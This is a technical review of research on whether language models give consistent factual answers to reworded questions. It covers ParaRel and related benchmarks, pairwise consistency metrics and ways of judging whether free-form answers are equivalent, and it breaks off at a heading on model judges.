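# Consistency of language models' factual answers across paraphrased questions

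## What it means to give the same answer to a reworded question

A language model is consistent to the extent that it gives the same answer when people ask the same thing in different words. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, illustrate inconsistency with three unfinished sentences about where the Scottish painter Anne Redpath died. "Anne Redpath passed away in" is completed with Edinburgh, the correct answer, "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London, and "Anne Redpath expired at" with Southampton. The example isn't attributed to a particular model, but the paper goes on to measure the same kind of disagreement in real models.

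Someone who asks only once sees one of the three answers and can't tell that another phrasing would have produced a different city. Ordinary accuracy tests have the same weakness because they usually ask each question in only one wording. Whether the model gets credit for Redpath's place of death then depends on the wording the test's designers happened to choose.

### How a model arrives at an answer

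A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model should give "Charles" a high probability. After adding "Charles" to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" should have the highest. The model produces longer answers the same way, one token at a time.

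Something still has to pick a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one. Sampling, which is more common in practice, draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting known as temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If the model's raw score for token $i$ is $u_i$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

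In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with four candidate words, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

In principle, greedy decoding returns the same string every time the preceding text is identical, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer to two different wordings. "Passed away in" and "life ended in" are different texts, and the model computes separate answer probabilities for each. Suppose Edinburgh leads London by 41% to 39% after the first wording. If the second wording shifts a couple of points from Edinburgh to London, the model outputs "London", and the output doesn't show how close the probabilities were. If Edinburgh had led by 95% to 2%, the same shift would not have changed the answer.

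Training does not explicitly tie together the answers to paraphrased questions either. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes large amounts of text and incurs a penalty of $-\log p$ at each position, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No term in that penalty compares the probabilities after two sentences that mean the same. The later stages, in which the model learns from good responses to instructions and then from people's preferences between replies, also work on one prompt at a time in their standard form. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) noted that nothing in the training of an earlier generation of models explicitly targets consistency. Consistency can still arise as a by-product, since a model trained on many phrasings of the fact of Redpath's death has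 some pressure towards answering Edinburgh in all of them, but how much arises has to be measured.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the missing guarantee a mathematical form. Inside the model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, $h$. For two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in the log probability of a given next token obeys, approximately,

$$|\Delta \log p| \le \|\nabla_h \log p\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

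The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability responds to changes in $h$, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' internal representations. Liu and Chu found that in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this distance grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The model therefore did not draw same-meaning prompts together as it processed them, which would have forced the probabilities to match. But the product of the two factors is only an upper bound, so a large value allows the probabilities to differ without showing that they do. Their models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most of their tests varied the instructions around a multiple-choice question.

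### Facts and paraphrases

Researchers who test for consistency need questions with a settled answer, so they break knowledge into facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. In the fact that Redpath died in Edinburgh, Redpath is the subject, "place of death" is the relation and Edinburgh is the object. Each wording is a template with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, so the same template works for anyone whose place of death is recorded.

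Different answers to a reworded question contradict each other only if the relation being asked about allows one correct answer. A person dies in only one place, so two different cities cannot both be right. But a country can share a border with several others. Asked which country borders Greece, a model may answer Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another, and both are correct. Elazar and colleagues therefore leave such relations out of their consistency measure. Even "place of death" has a single answer in only one direction, because the question of who died in Edinburgh has thousands of correct answers.

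Some relations have more than one correct answer even though they appear to have only one. Hagström and colleagues dropped the official-language relation from ParaRel, the test set that Elazar and colleagues built, after finding that 280 of the relation's 900 entries were duplicates. They also found that ParaRel listed the SNES-CD, a games console, once with Sony as its maker and once with Nintendo, so switching between those two answers would not be an error.

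Two answers can also differ only in how specific they are. Elazar and colleagues treat two different cities as contradictory birthplaces, but a city and its country as compatible. A program that only compares strings misses this distinction. Hagström and colleagues point out that the permitted answers for "born in" include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that gives one and then the other is counted as inconsistent. Answers are even harder to compare when the model writes them freely.

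"The same question" needs to be defined as carefully as "the same answer". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as two units of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. Its example rewords an instruction not to "postpone" what you seek to do as an instruction not to "delay" what you seek to accomplish. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition is universally accepted and collects looser ones, including one that requires only that sentences appear in similar contexts.

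*What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the looser term quasi-paraphrase for sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. Saying that a school's buses "seat" 40 students means the same as saying they "accommodate" 40 students. Saying they "cram in" 40 students adds a complaint, but Bhagat and Hovy still accept it as a quasi-paraphrase. Some of their 25 types allow much larger differences in meaning. For example, they count "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", though a model that treated those two alike would be making a mistake.

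Elazar and colleagues call their own templates quasi-paraphrases, though experts reviewed every one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for newer chat models, requiring the reworded question to ask for exactly the same information. One model checks for this, and a second checks for entailment in both directions, meaning that the truth of either statement guarantees the truth of the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

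The two standards can differ even on ordinary questions. "Where was she born?" and "What city does she come from?" have the same answer for most people, but may have different answers for a woman born in Glasgow and raised in Leeds. A study that treats the two questions as paraphrases will record two different but correct answers as inconsistent.

### Counting agreement

In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of consistency. For paraphrased questions, the relevant kind is what they call semantic consistency, which requires that $f(X) = f(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ mean the same, where $f(X)$ is the model's answer to $X$. Elazar and colleagues state explicitly that consistent answers need not be true, and they measure correctness separately.

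To turn the equation into a score, take a paraphrase set, a group of differently worded questions that all ask for one fact, and compare the answers two at a time. Each of $n$ wordings can pair with $n-1$ others, which counts every pair twice, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Pairwise consistency is the share of them that agree:

$$\text{pairwise consistency} = \frac{\text{number of agreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

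Suppose a model answers "Edinburgh" to four wordings of the Redpath question and "London" to a fifth. The five answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Only the 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs of Edinburghs agree, so pairwise consistency is 60%. Average accuracy over the five wordings is 80%. For two other measures, each fact as a whole counts as either correct or incorrect. The all-correct rate is the share of facts that the model answers correctly under every wording tried, and the any-correct rate is the share that it answers correctly under at least one. This fact counts as correct only for the any-correct rate.

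Other sets of answers to the same five wordings separate the measures further:

| Answers to five wordings | Pairwise consistency | Average accuracy | All-correct | Any-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh five times | 100% | 100% | pass | pass |
| Edinburgh four times, London once | 60% | 80% | fail | pass |
| Edinburgh once, London four times | 60% | 20% | fail | pass |
| London five times | 100% | 0% | fail | fail |
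| Five different cities, one of them Edinburgh | 0% | 20% | fail | pass |

A model that answers "London" to every question is perfectly consistent but usually wrong. Elazar and colleagues report results for a similar baseline, which ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

When a relation has only one correct answer, a model that is right under every wording is necessarily consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a study of answers across languages, warns that a method may therefore raise consistency simply by raising accuracy. To separate the two, the study sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one, or neither is correct. Two correct answers must agree, and a correct answer must disagree with a wrong one, so only pairs of wrong answers can either agree or disagree. In practice,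 accuracy and consistency often rise together. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.79 between them among larger models, though some weak models combined high consistency with low accuracy.

A single wrong answer among otherwise correct ones affects a fact's scores more when a study uses few wordings. With five wordings, it makes 40% of the fact's pairs inconsistent and lowers its average accuracy by 20 percentage points; with ten, it makes 20% of the pairs inconsistent and lowers accuracy by 10 points. Adding wordings does not systematically raise or lower pairwise consistency or average accuracy, but it cannot raise the all-correct rate or lower the any-correct rate. Faghih and colleagues treat the any-correct rate as an approximate upper bound on the knowledge a model holds, but lucky guesses also count towards it, and each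 added wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

Sampling can also change an answer, even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 80% and London 20% under every wording. If its answers are sampled, two of them will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so the 60% in the worked example would not be unusual for this model. A same-wording control accounts for this by asking the identical question several times to measure how much the answers vary without rewording. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high temperature can inflate apparent inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it would not normally produce.

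Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between answers to an identical prompt but doesn't always eliminate it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the variation to the load on the server. The number of requests a machine processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. The two birthplaces are compatible, so no fact changed, but a study without a control could mistake such noise for an effect of wording.

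A model that gives the same answer each time it receives a prompt may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models that ranked genes from experimental data could return nearly the same list each time they received one prompt, but a different list for a similar prompt. That task is not factual recall, and the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

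Some other changes in a model's answer are outside the scope of this report. A question can be ambiguous. "Audi R8" is the name of both a racing car and a sports car, so a model that describes first one and then the other has not contradicted itself. A user who replies "Are you sure?" has added something new to the conversation, so the model is no longer answering the same question. Opinions have no recorded answer to check against, and Novikova and colleagues class moral consistency as a separate kind. Formatting is also a separate variable. Faghih and colleagues cite work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, so a study of wording has to keep the formatting fixed.

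## Fill-in-the-blank tests with sets of paraphrases

The first widely used test of language models' factual knowledge, from 2019, had only one wording per relation. Researchers added sets of paraphrases two years later. The main model in both tests was BERT, released by Google in 2018, which has at most 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT takes a sentence with a word hidden and uses the text on both sides to compute a probability for every word that could fill the gap. It doesn't write text as a chat model does. Few people would ask BERT a question today, and its scores are only of historical interest, but later tests used the same design and had several of the same faults.

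### One template per relation

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns database entries into fill-in-the-blank queries. Its largest part draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The researchers wrote one template for each relation. They counted a model as knowing that Dante was born in Florence if it ranked Florence above some 21,000 other words for the blank in "Dante was born in ___." BERT-large, the larger of two BERT versions, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

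For some relations, Petroni and colleagues found other templates that worked better than their own. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's knowledge, since a model that fails under one template might succeed under another. They defended this approach by pointing out that a conventional database has the same limitation. If it stores a relation as "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing. The comparison is imperfect because a database's users can look up the right label, but nobody has a list of the wordings that work best on a given language model.

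A model may fail to produce a fact with one template but produce it with a paraphrase. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), BERT completes "DirectX is developed by" with Intel but "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, the correct answer. The published log probabilities convert to about 35% for Intel and 11% for Microsoft after "developed", and to 10% and 11% after "created". Microsoft's probability barely changed, so it became the top answer because Intel's fell.

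To find out how loose the lower bound was, Jiang and colleagues gathered up to 40 alternative templates per relation. They extracted some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object, and made others by translating a template into German and back. They then combined the templates, scoring each possible answer $y$ for a subject $x$ by

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i),$$

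where $t_i$ is the $i$-th template and the weights $w_i$, which add up to 1, reflect how well each template did on a separate set of facts. BERT-base, the smaller version, rose from 31.1% with LAMA's templates to 34.1% with the best single template for each relation, and to 39.6% with templates combined. For BERT-large, better single templates alone raised accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%.

Showing the model solved examples helped even more. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, found that BERT-large's most likely completion of "Rodmarton is a" was "farmer", although Rodmarton is an English village. With "Nantmor is a village" in front of the query, the model gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. Ten such examples raised its accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata facts from 32.5% to 44.8%. Much of the gain came from relations with vague templates, where the examples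 made clear what kind of answer to give.

On LAMA's separate set of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, however, ten examples lowered BERT's accuracy from 10.5% to 7.0%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing some of these answers from people's names, and that the examples interfered with the guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with the Swedish author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or may only have linked a Swedish-sounding name to Sweden. One template can therefore overstate a model's knowledge as well as understate it, and LAMA's score is a lower bound only if the correct answers aren't guesses.

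### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to measure how much answers vary between templates. It has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.6. They started with LAMA's own templates and added those from Jiang and colleagues' collection that were paraphrases. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing known subject-object pairs, extracted more templates from these by hand, and wrote others themselves. Two other experts reviewed the whole set, correcting templates and discarding any they couldn't agree on.

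To check the result, graduate students judged 156 pairs, each a LAMA template and one of its supposed paraphrases, with real names filled in. They also judged 61 control pairs whose templates came from different relations. Their verdicts matched the researchers' on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because only one student judged each pair, and students got a second look at any pair where they first disagreed with the researchers.

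BERT often fills a blank with a word that fits the grammar but doesn't answer the question. In a sentence about where a television series originally aired, it may choose "tv" instead of the name of a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore let models choose only from a list of all the correct answers in the data for that relation, which for birthplaces includes Paris, London and Tokyo. They also dropped facts whose answer was more than one token long in any model's vocabulary. Seven of the 38 relations, such as shared borders, allow several correct answers, so the consistency scores cover only the other 31. Each score is an average over relations, and consistency varies widely between them.

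| Model | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest object every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are later variants of BERT. The accuracy column uses only LAMA's original template, so it gives the score from a test with one wording. BERT-large scored 48.1% on that template. It was right with every wording for 29.5% of facts (all-correct) and with at least one wording for 65.7% (any-correct), so for 36% of facts, whether it was right depended on the wording.

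The baseline in the top row always gives the most common object, regardless of the person or product in question. On the all-correct rate, a strict measure, BERT-large beat this baseline by only 6.4 percentage points, and RoBERTa-large fell just short of it.

BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one template, with pairwise consistency of 65.2% for those facts and 48.1% for the rest. Elazar and colleagues take the gap to mean that a model is more consistent when it has the knowledge. But part of the gap results from how the groups are defined. The first group includes every fact that the model got right under all templates, and those facts are 100% consistent by definition. They make up about 45% of the group (29.5 out of 65.7), so the remaining facts must average roughly 37%, which is below the 48.1% for facts that BERT-large never got right. This estimate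 is rough because the published figures are averages over relations. The two groups also aren't directly comparable, since a fact that is right under only some templates must produce at least one disagreement. Still, when BERT-large got a fact right under one template, its answers under the others were not dependable.

Small grammatical changes could alter an answer. BERT-large completed "iCloud, created by" with Google and "iCloud was created by" with Sony, when the correct answer is Apple. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gave the same answer to both templates in 67.5% of pairs that use the same key words but link subject and object through different grammatical structures. When the structure also matched and the templates differed only in details such as tense or word order, the figure was 78.7%. These pairs come from different subsets of the templates, so the two figures aren't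 strictly comparable with the overall 61.1%.

### Repairs and checks

Some of the inconsistency measured with ParaRel came from flaws in the test itself. Hagström and colleagues created a revised version, ParaRel\*, by removing the official-language relation and, from the remaining relations, every entry that had the same subject and relation as another entry. This left 30 relations and 21,830 of the original 23,097 facts. The changes barely affected the results. On the revised test, BERT-large had a pairwise consistency of 0.60, an accuracy of 0.48 and an all-correct rate of 0.29, all within about one percentage point of the original figures.

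Faults in the wording mattered more. Hagström and colleagues checked for four features of the test that might affect consistency:

- Some candidate lists contain answers that overlap in meaning. The list for religions includes "Catholicism", "Christian" and "Christianity", and a switch between the last two counts as an inconsistency.
- Some templates are unidiomatic, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", or produce ungrammatical sentences such as "is France citizen".
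- Some answers fit badly into an otherwise normal template, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun".
- Some subjects give the answer away. A model can complete "Nokia N9 is produced by" by copying a word.

The table compares pairwise consistency with and without each feature for BERT-large and the largest model in LLaMA, a family Meta released in 2023.

| Feature | BERT-large, with | BERT-large, without | LLaMA 65B, with | LLaMA 65B, without |
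|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping answers in the list | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| One unidiomatic template in the pair | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Answer fits badly into the sentence | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Subject resembles the answer | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The first row is the weakest evidence because it compares 12 relations with 18 different ones, and those 18 may be easier for other reasons. The other rows compare cases within the same relations, but the row on badly fitting answers covers only three relations. Unlike the other features, the last one makes a model look more consistent than it would be if it had to recall the fact.

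One of ParaRel's own examples of inconsistency uses the template "is native to", which Hagström and colleagues list as unidiomatic. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. English speakers often use "is native to" for plants and animals, which may be why the model answered Madagascar. A reader would still understand the sentence, so it is debatable whether the fault lies with the template or the model. Hagström and colleagues think a good model should give the same answer despite such mild oddities. Unidiomatic templates can't account for all of the inconsistency, since LLaMA 65B scored only 0.77 on pairs in which both templates were idiomatic.

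### Larger models and other languages

Hagström and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA to see whether larger models are more consistent. Pairwise consistency was 0.67 with 7 billion parameters, 0.68 with 13 billion, 0.70 with 33 billion and 0.71 with 65 billion, a gain of roughly one percentage point per doubling in size. Accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.75 over the same range, and the all-correct rate from 0.36 to 0.43. On facts that a model got wrong under every template, consistency was 0.48 for the smallest model and 0.50 for the other three, so wrong answers did not become more consistent beyond 13 billion parameters.

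The smallest LLaMA model has about twenty times as many parameters as BERT-large, but its consistency was only 0.07 higher. The two models also had different training data, and the queries suit BERT better, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing LLaMA models with each other isolates it better, and suggests that consistency improved slowly with size alone. Atlas, a far smaller system that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, scored higher than every LLaMA model.

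All these results are for English. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) machine-translated ParaRel's templates to make mParaRel, which covers 46 languages. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages, rejecting 16% and amending another 20%. Two multilingual relatives of BERT, mBERT and XLM-R, both averaged a pairwise consistency of 0.43 across the languages, while mBERT scored 0.53 in English. Translation errors could explain some of the shortfall, but correcting the reviewed templates changed the scores by only a point or two in a couple of languages. In Japanese, mBERT was 52% consistent but only 15% accurate, partly because it kept answering with the same common word. Removing the full stop from the end of each English query lowered the original BERT's consistency from 0.57 to 0.53 and its accuracy from 0.39 to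 0.32.

### Candidate lists and newer models

A candidate list keeps out "tv" and other irrelevant completions, but it also hides errors that a user would see. The model has to name a city even when it would otherwise have produced something useless, and it can't answer "I don't know". A short list also makes agreement by chance more likely. ParaRel's list of continents has five entries, so a model that picked one at random each time would give matching answers on 20% of pairs. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the lists make the task easier and expect consistency to be lower without them.

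Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, did not use the lists. They also objected that many of ParaRel's templates are near-copies, such as "works as" and "who works as", which probably makes agreement easier too. Their own test, MyriadLAMA, has 100 templates per relation, made up of five they wrote by hand and 19 GPT-4 rewordings of each. BERT-large's pairwise consistency was 17% on MyriadLAMA and 61% on ParaRel. The difference isn't due only to the missing lists, because MyriadLAMA's templates are more varied and it also changes the names it uses for each subject.

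The same test shows that the format suits newer models poorly. Models such as Llama 3 write from left to right, so they cannot use the words after a blank to fill it in. Zhao and colleagues instead instructed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the missing word. Its consistency was 2.4% with the instruction alone, 21.6% with four solved examples from assorted relations, and 40.2% with four examples that used the same relation and template as the query. The model's stored knowledge was the same in all three cases, so much of the difference must have come from how well it understood the task and the form its answers took. The lowest figure therefore reveals little about how stable the model's factual knowledge is.

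Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, avoid this problem by filling the blank themselves. They put each candidate into the sentence in turn and take the version that the model finds most probable. For a model that writes from left to right, the score of a sentence $x$ is

$$\log P(x) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The blank can be anywhere, and answers can be more than one token long. BERT needs a variant that hides one token at a time. On the same 7,731 facts, with five templates per relation, BERT-large was 19.3% accurate and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 62.2% accurate.

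The newer models were much more accurate, but wording still affected them. Kissling and colleagues measured calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, rather than pairwise consistency. With a single template, the confidence of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was off by 11.4 percentage points on average. When they averaged its confidence over the five templates, counting a template as zero if it produced a different answer, the error fell to 3.4 points. Averaging would have changed nothing if wording had no effect on the model. This is only indirect evidence of inconsistent answers, because confidence can vary while the answer stays the same. For Llama 3.1, the gap between the two most probable candidates on one template did slightly better than averaging over five.

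Chat models can also choose from a list directly, which turns the fill-in-the-blank query into a multiple-choice question. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available models on 16,637 such questions built from Wikidata facts. It reworded only the instructions, not the questions or their options, so the results show the effect of the test's framing rather than of paraphrasing the question. A concise version of the instructions lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 36.9% to 10.4% and raised that of IBM's Granite 3.3 from 22.7% to 37.5%, reversing the two models' ranking. "I don't know" was one of the options and counted as wrong, so such a shift doesn't necessarily mean that a model switched to a different fact.

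## How to decide whether two free-form answers state the same fact

ParaRel has models choose from a list of candidate answers, so a program can check whether two answers match exactly, but chat models write answers in their own words. A model asked where Anne Redpath died might reply "Edinburgh", "She died in Edinburgh" or "The Scottish capital", and a program that checks for exact matches would count these as three different answers. A study of free-form answers therefore needs a test of answer equivalence, which is a rule for deciding whether two differently phrased answers state the same fact.

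Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, built such a test into pairwise consistency. For the answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to $n$ wordings of a question,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j),$$

where $f$ scores the agreement between two answers from 0 to 1. If $f$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to Elazar and colleagues' measure. The choice of $f$ makes an enormous difference. Raj and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 answers with several versions of it, and consistency ranged from 19.8% when $f$ counted shared names to 92.3% when it compared embeddings.

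### Comparing words and embeddings

Exact match is the simplest test. A program converts both answers to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and checks whether the resulting strings are identical. This matches "The Beatles." with "beatles", but not "She died in Edinburgh" with "Edinburgh". Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people grade 141 short answers from two models. Exact match against a list of reference answers rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the misses came from incomplete or faulty lists, and others from phrasing. In a consistency test, if a model answers one wording of a question with a single word and another with a full sentence, exact match can mark the first answer right and the second wrong, so the model appears to have changed its answer even though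 it stated the same fact both times.

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual score, F1, combines the share $P$ of the first answer's words that appear in the second with the share $R$ of the second's words that appear in the first:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Word-overlap F1 can score contradictory answers higher than equivalent ones. "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh" score 0.4, while "She died in Edinburgh" and "She died in London" share three of their four words and score 0.75. Another option is to accept any answer that contains the reference answer. In Feng and colleagues' sample, this reduced the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. It would also accept "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" when the reference is "Earth".

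Embeddings avoid the dependence on exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ measures their similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) embed each answer together with its question, then repeatedly merge the closest groups of answers while their average similarity is at least 0.95. They chose this threshold because it worked best for detecting wrong answers, so the groups may not match people's judgements of which answers state the same fact.

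Embeddings can rate contradictory answers as similar. For example, two sentences that name different cities as Redpath's place of death have the same topic and nearly the same words. Raj and colleagues tried BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their individual words, and found that it barely separated the models. Its scores stayed between 85.6% and 92.3% for every model and decoding method they tested, while a score based on entailment ranged from 4.4% to 42.5%.

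### Entailment in both directions

Faghih and colleagues checked their reworded questions for entailment in both directions, and the same test can compare answers. The procedure Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) devised in *Semantic Uncertainty* first joins the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement that could entail anything. A small classifier then labels the relation between the two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The classifier runs again with the texts swapped, and the answers count as equivalent only if it finds entailment both times. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, the classifier was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

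When mutual entailment fails, it typically splits answers that a reader would group together. Abdaljalil and colleagues give six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. A reader would sort them into three groups, for Earth, Saturn and Mars, but mutual entailment produced five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the classifier didn't find the reverse, since the second sentence doesn't mention Earth. It also separated "I think it could be Earth" from "It is Earth". This is only one question, chosen by researchers promoting a rival method, but any answer with an extra detail can cause the same problem. For example, "Edinburgh, in 1965" entails "Edinburgh", but "Edinburgh" doesn't entail "Edinburgh, in 1965".

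### Groups of answers and the problem of Scotland

Researchers can also sort a set of answers into groups that share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every existing group. They add the answer to a group if the two answers entail each other, and start a new group if it fits none. This saves many comparisons but assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

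True equivalence has this property, but compatibility doesn't. "Scotland" is compatible with both "Glasgow" and "Edinburgh" as a place of death, and yet Glasgow and Edinburgh contradict each other. If a classifier or judge accepts compatible answers as matches, the result depends on how a study puts the pairs together. Here is what happens when a model gives these three answers to three wordings:

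| Rule | Pairs counted as agreeing | Pairwise consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Only the same place matches | None | 0% |
| Compatible places match; groups, starting from Edinburgh | Edinburgh–Scotland | 33% |
| Compatible places match; each pair judged separately | Edinburgh–Scotland, Glasgow–Scotland | 67% |
| Compatible places match; groups, starting from Scotland | All three | 100% |

The second and fourth rows use the same rule and the same answers in a different order. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) fixes the order by starting with the most probable answer, but its method still assumes transitivity. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links every pair that passes a mutual-entailment test and treats all connected answers as one group. Order then no longer matters, but Glasgow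 and Edinburgh are grouped together if each wrongly passes the test with Scotland. Judging each pair separately avoids grouping two answers through a third. This takes 45 comparisons for ten wordings, which is manageable for short answers.

Groups allow a different summary of consistency. In a second study, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used the entropy of the groups,

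$$H = -\sum_k \frac{|C_k|}{n} \log_2 \frac{|C_k|}{n},$$

where $|C_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. Entropy is 0 when all answers share a meaning. It is 0.72 for four Edinburghs and one London, and 2.32 for five different cities. Kuhn and colleagues had devised a similar quantity, semantic entropy, to predict which answers are wrong.

### Which measures track people's judgements

Raj and colleagues checked their measures against human judgement in both studies, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (for example, what happens if you eat watermelon seeds). In the 2022 study, OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, answered paraphrases of 100 questions, and three volunteers marked each of 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. The 2023 study repeated this with answers from text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3. The volunteers agreed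 closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 in the first study and 0.9 in the second. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the volunteers' verdicts.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of meaning groups | – | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | – |
| Trained paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Word overlap | 0.32 | 0.26 |
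| Shared names | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Entropy falls as agreement rises, so its 0.83 is the size of a negative correlation. The measures rank in the same order in both studies, which is reassuring because the two models were so different. But TruthfulQA is an odd benchmark for testing factual answers. An answer such as "Nothing; they are safe to eat" contains no name, which may be why shared names did so badly, and that measure could do better on birthplaces. A correlation also shows only whether a measure ranks answers as people do, so a measure could correlate well with people's judgments and still put every consistency score 20 points too low.

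*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human's. One person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions, 100 per question, by meaning. On questions where that person found more than one meaning, mutual entailment agreed with the human sorting on 84% of pairs when a language model judged entailment and 85% when a small classifier did. Embeddings agreed on between 66% and 82% of pairs, depending on the method and threshold. These questions had several correct answers ("Name a continent on Earth"), so the figures may not apply to questions with only one. *SePer* (2025) also found that entailment matched human labels of equivalence much better than word matching did, and almost as well as GPT-4 did.

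### Model judges

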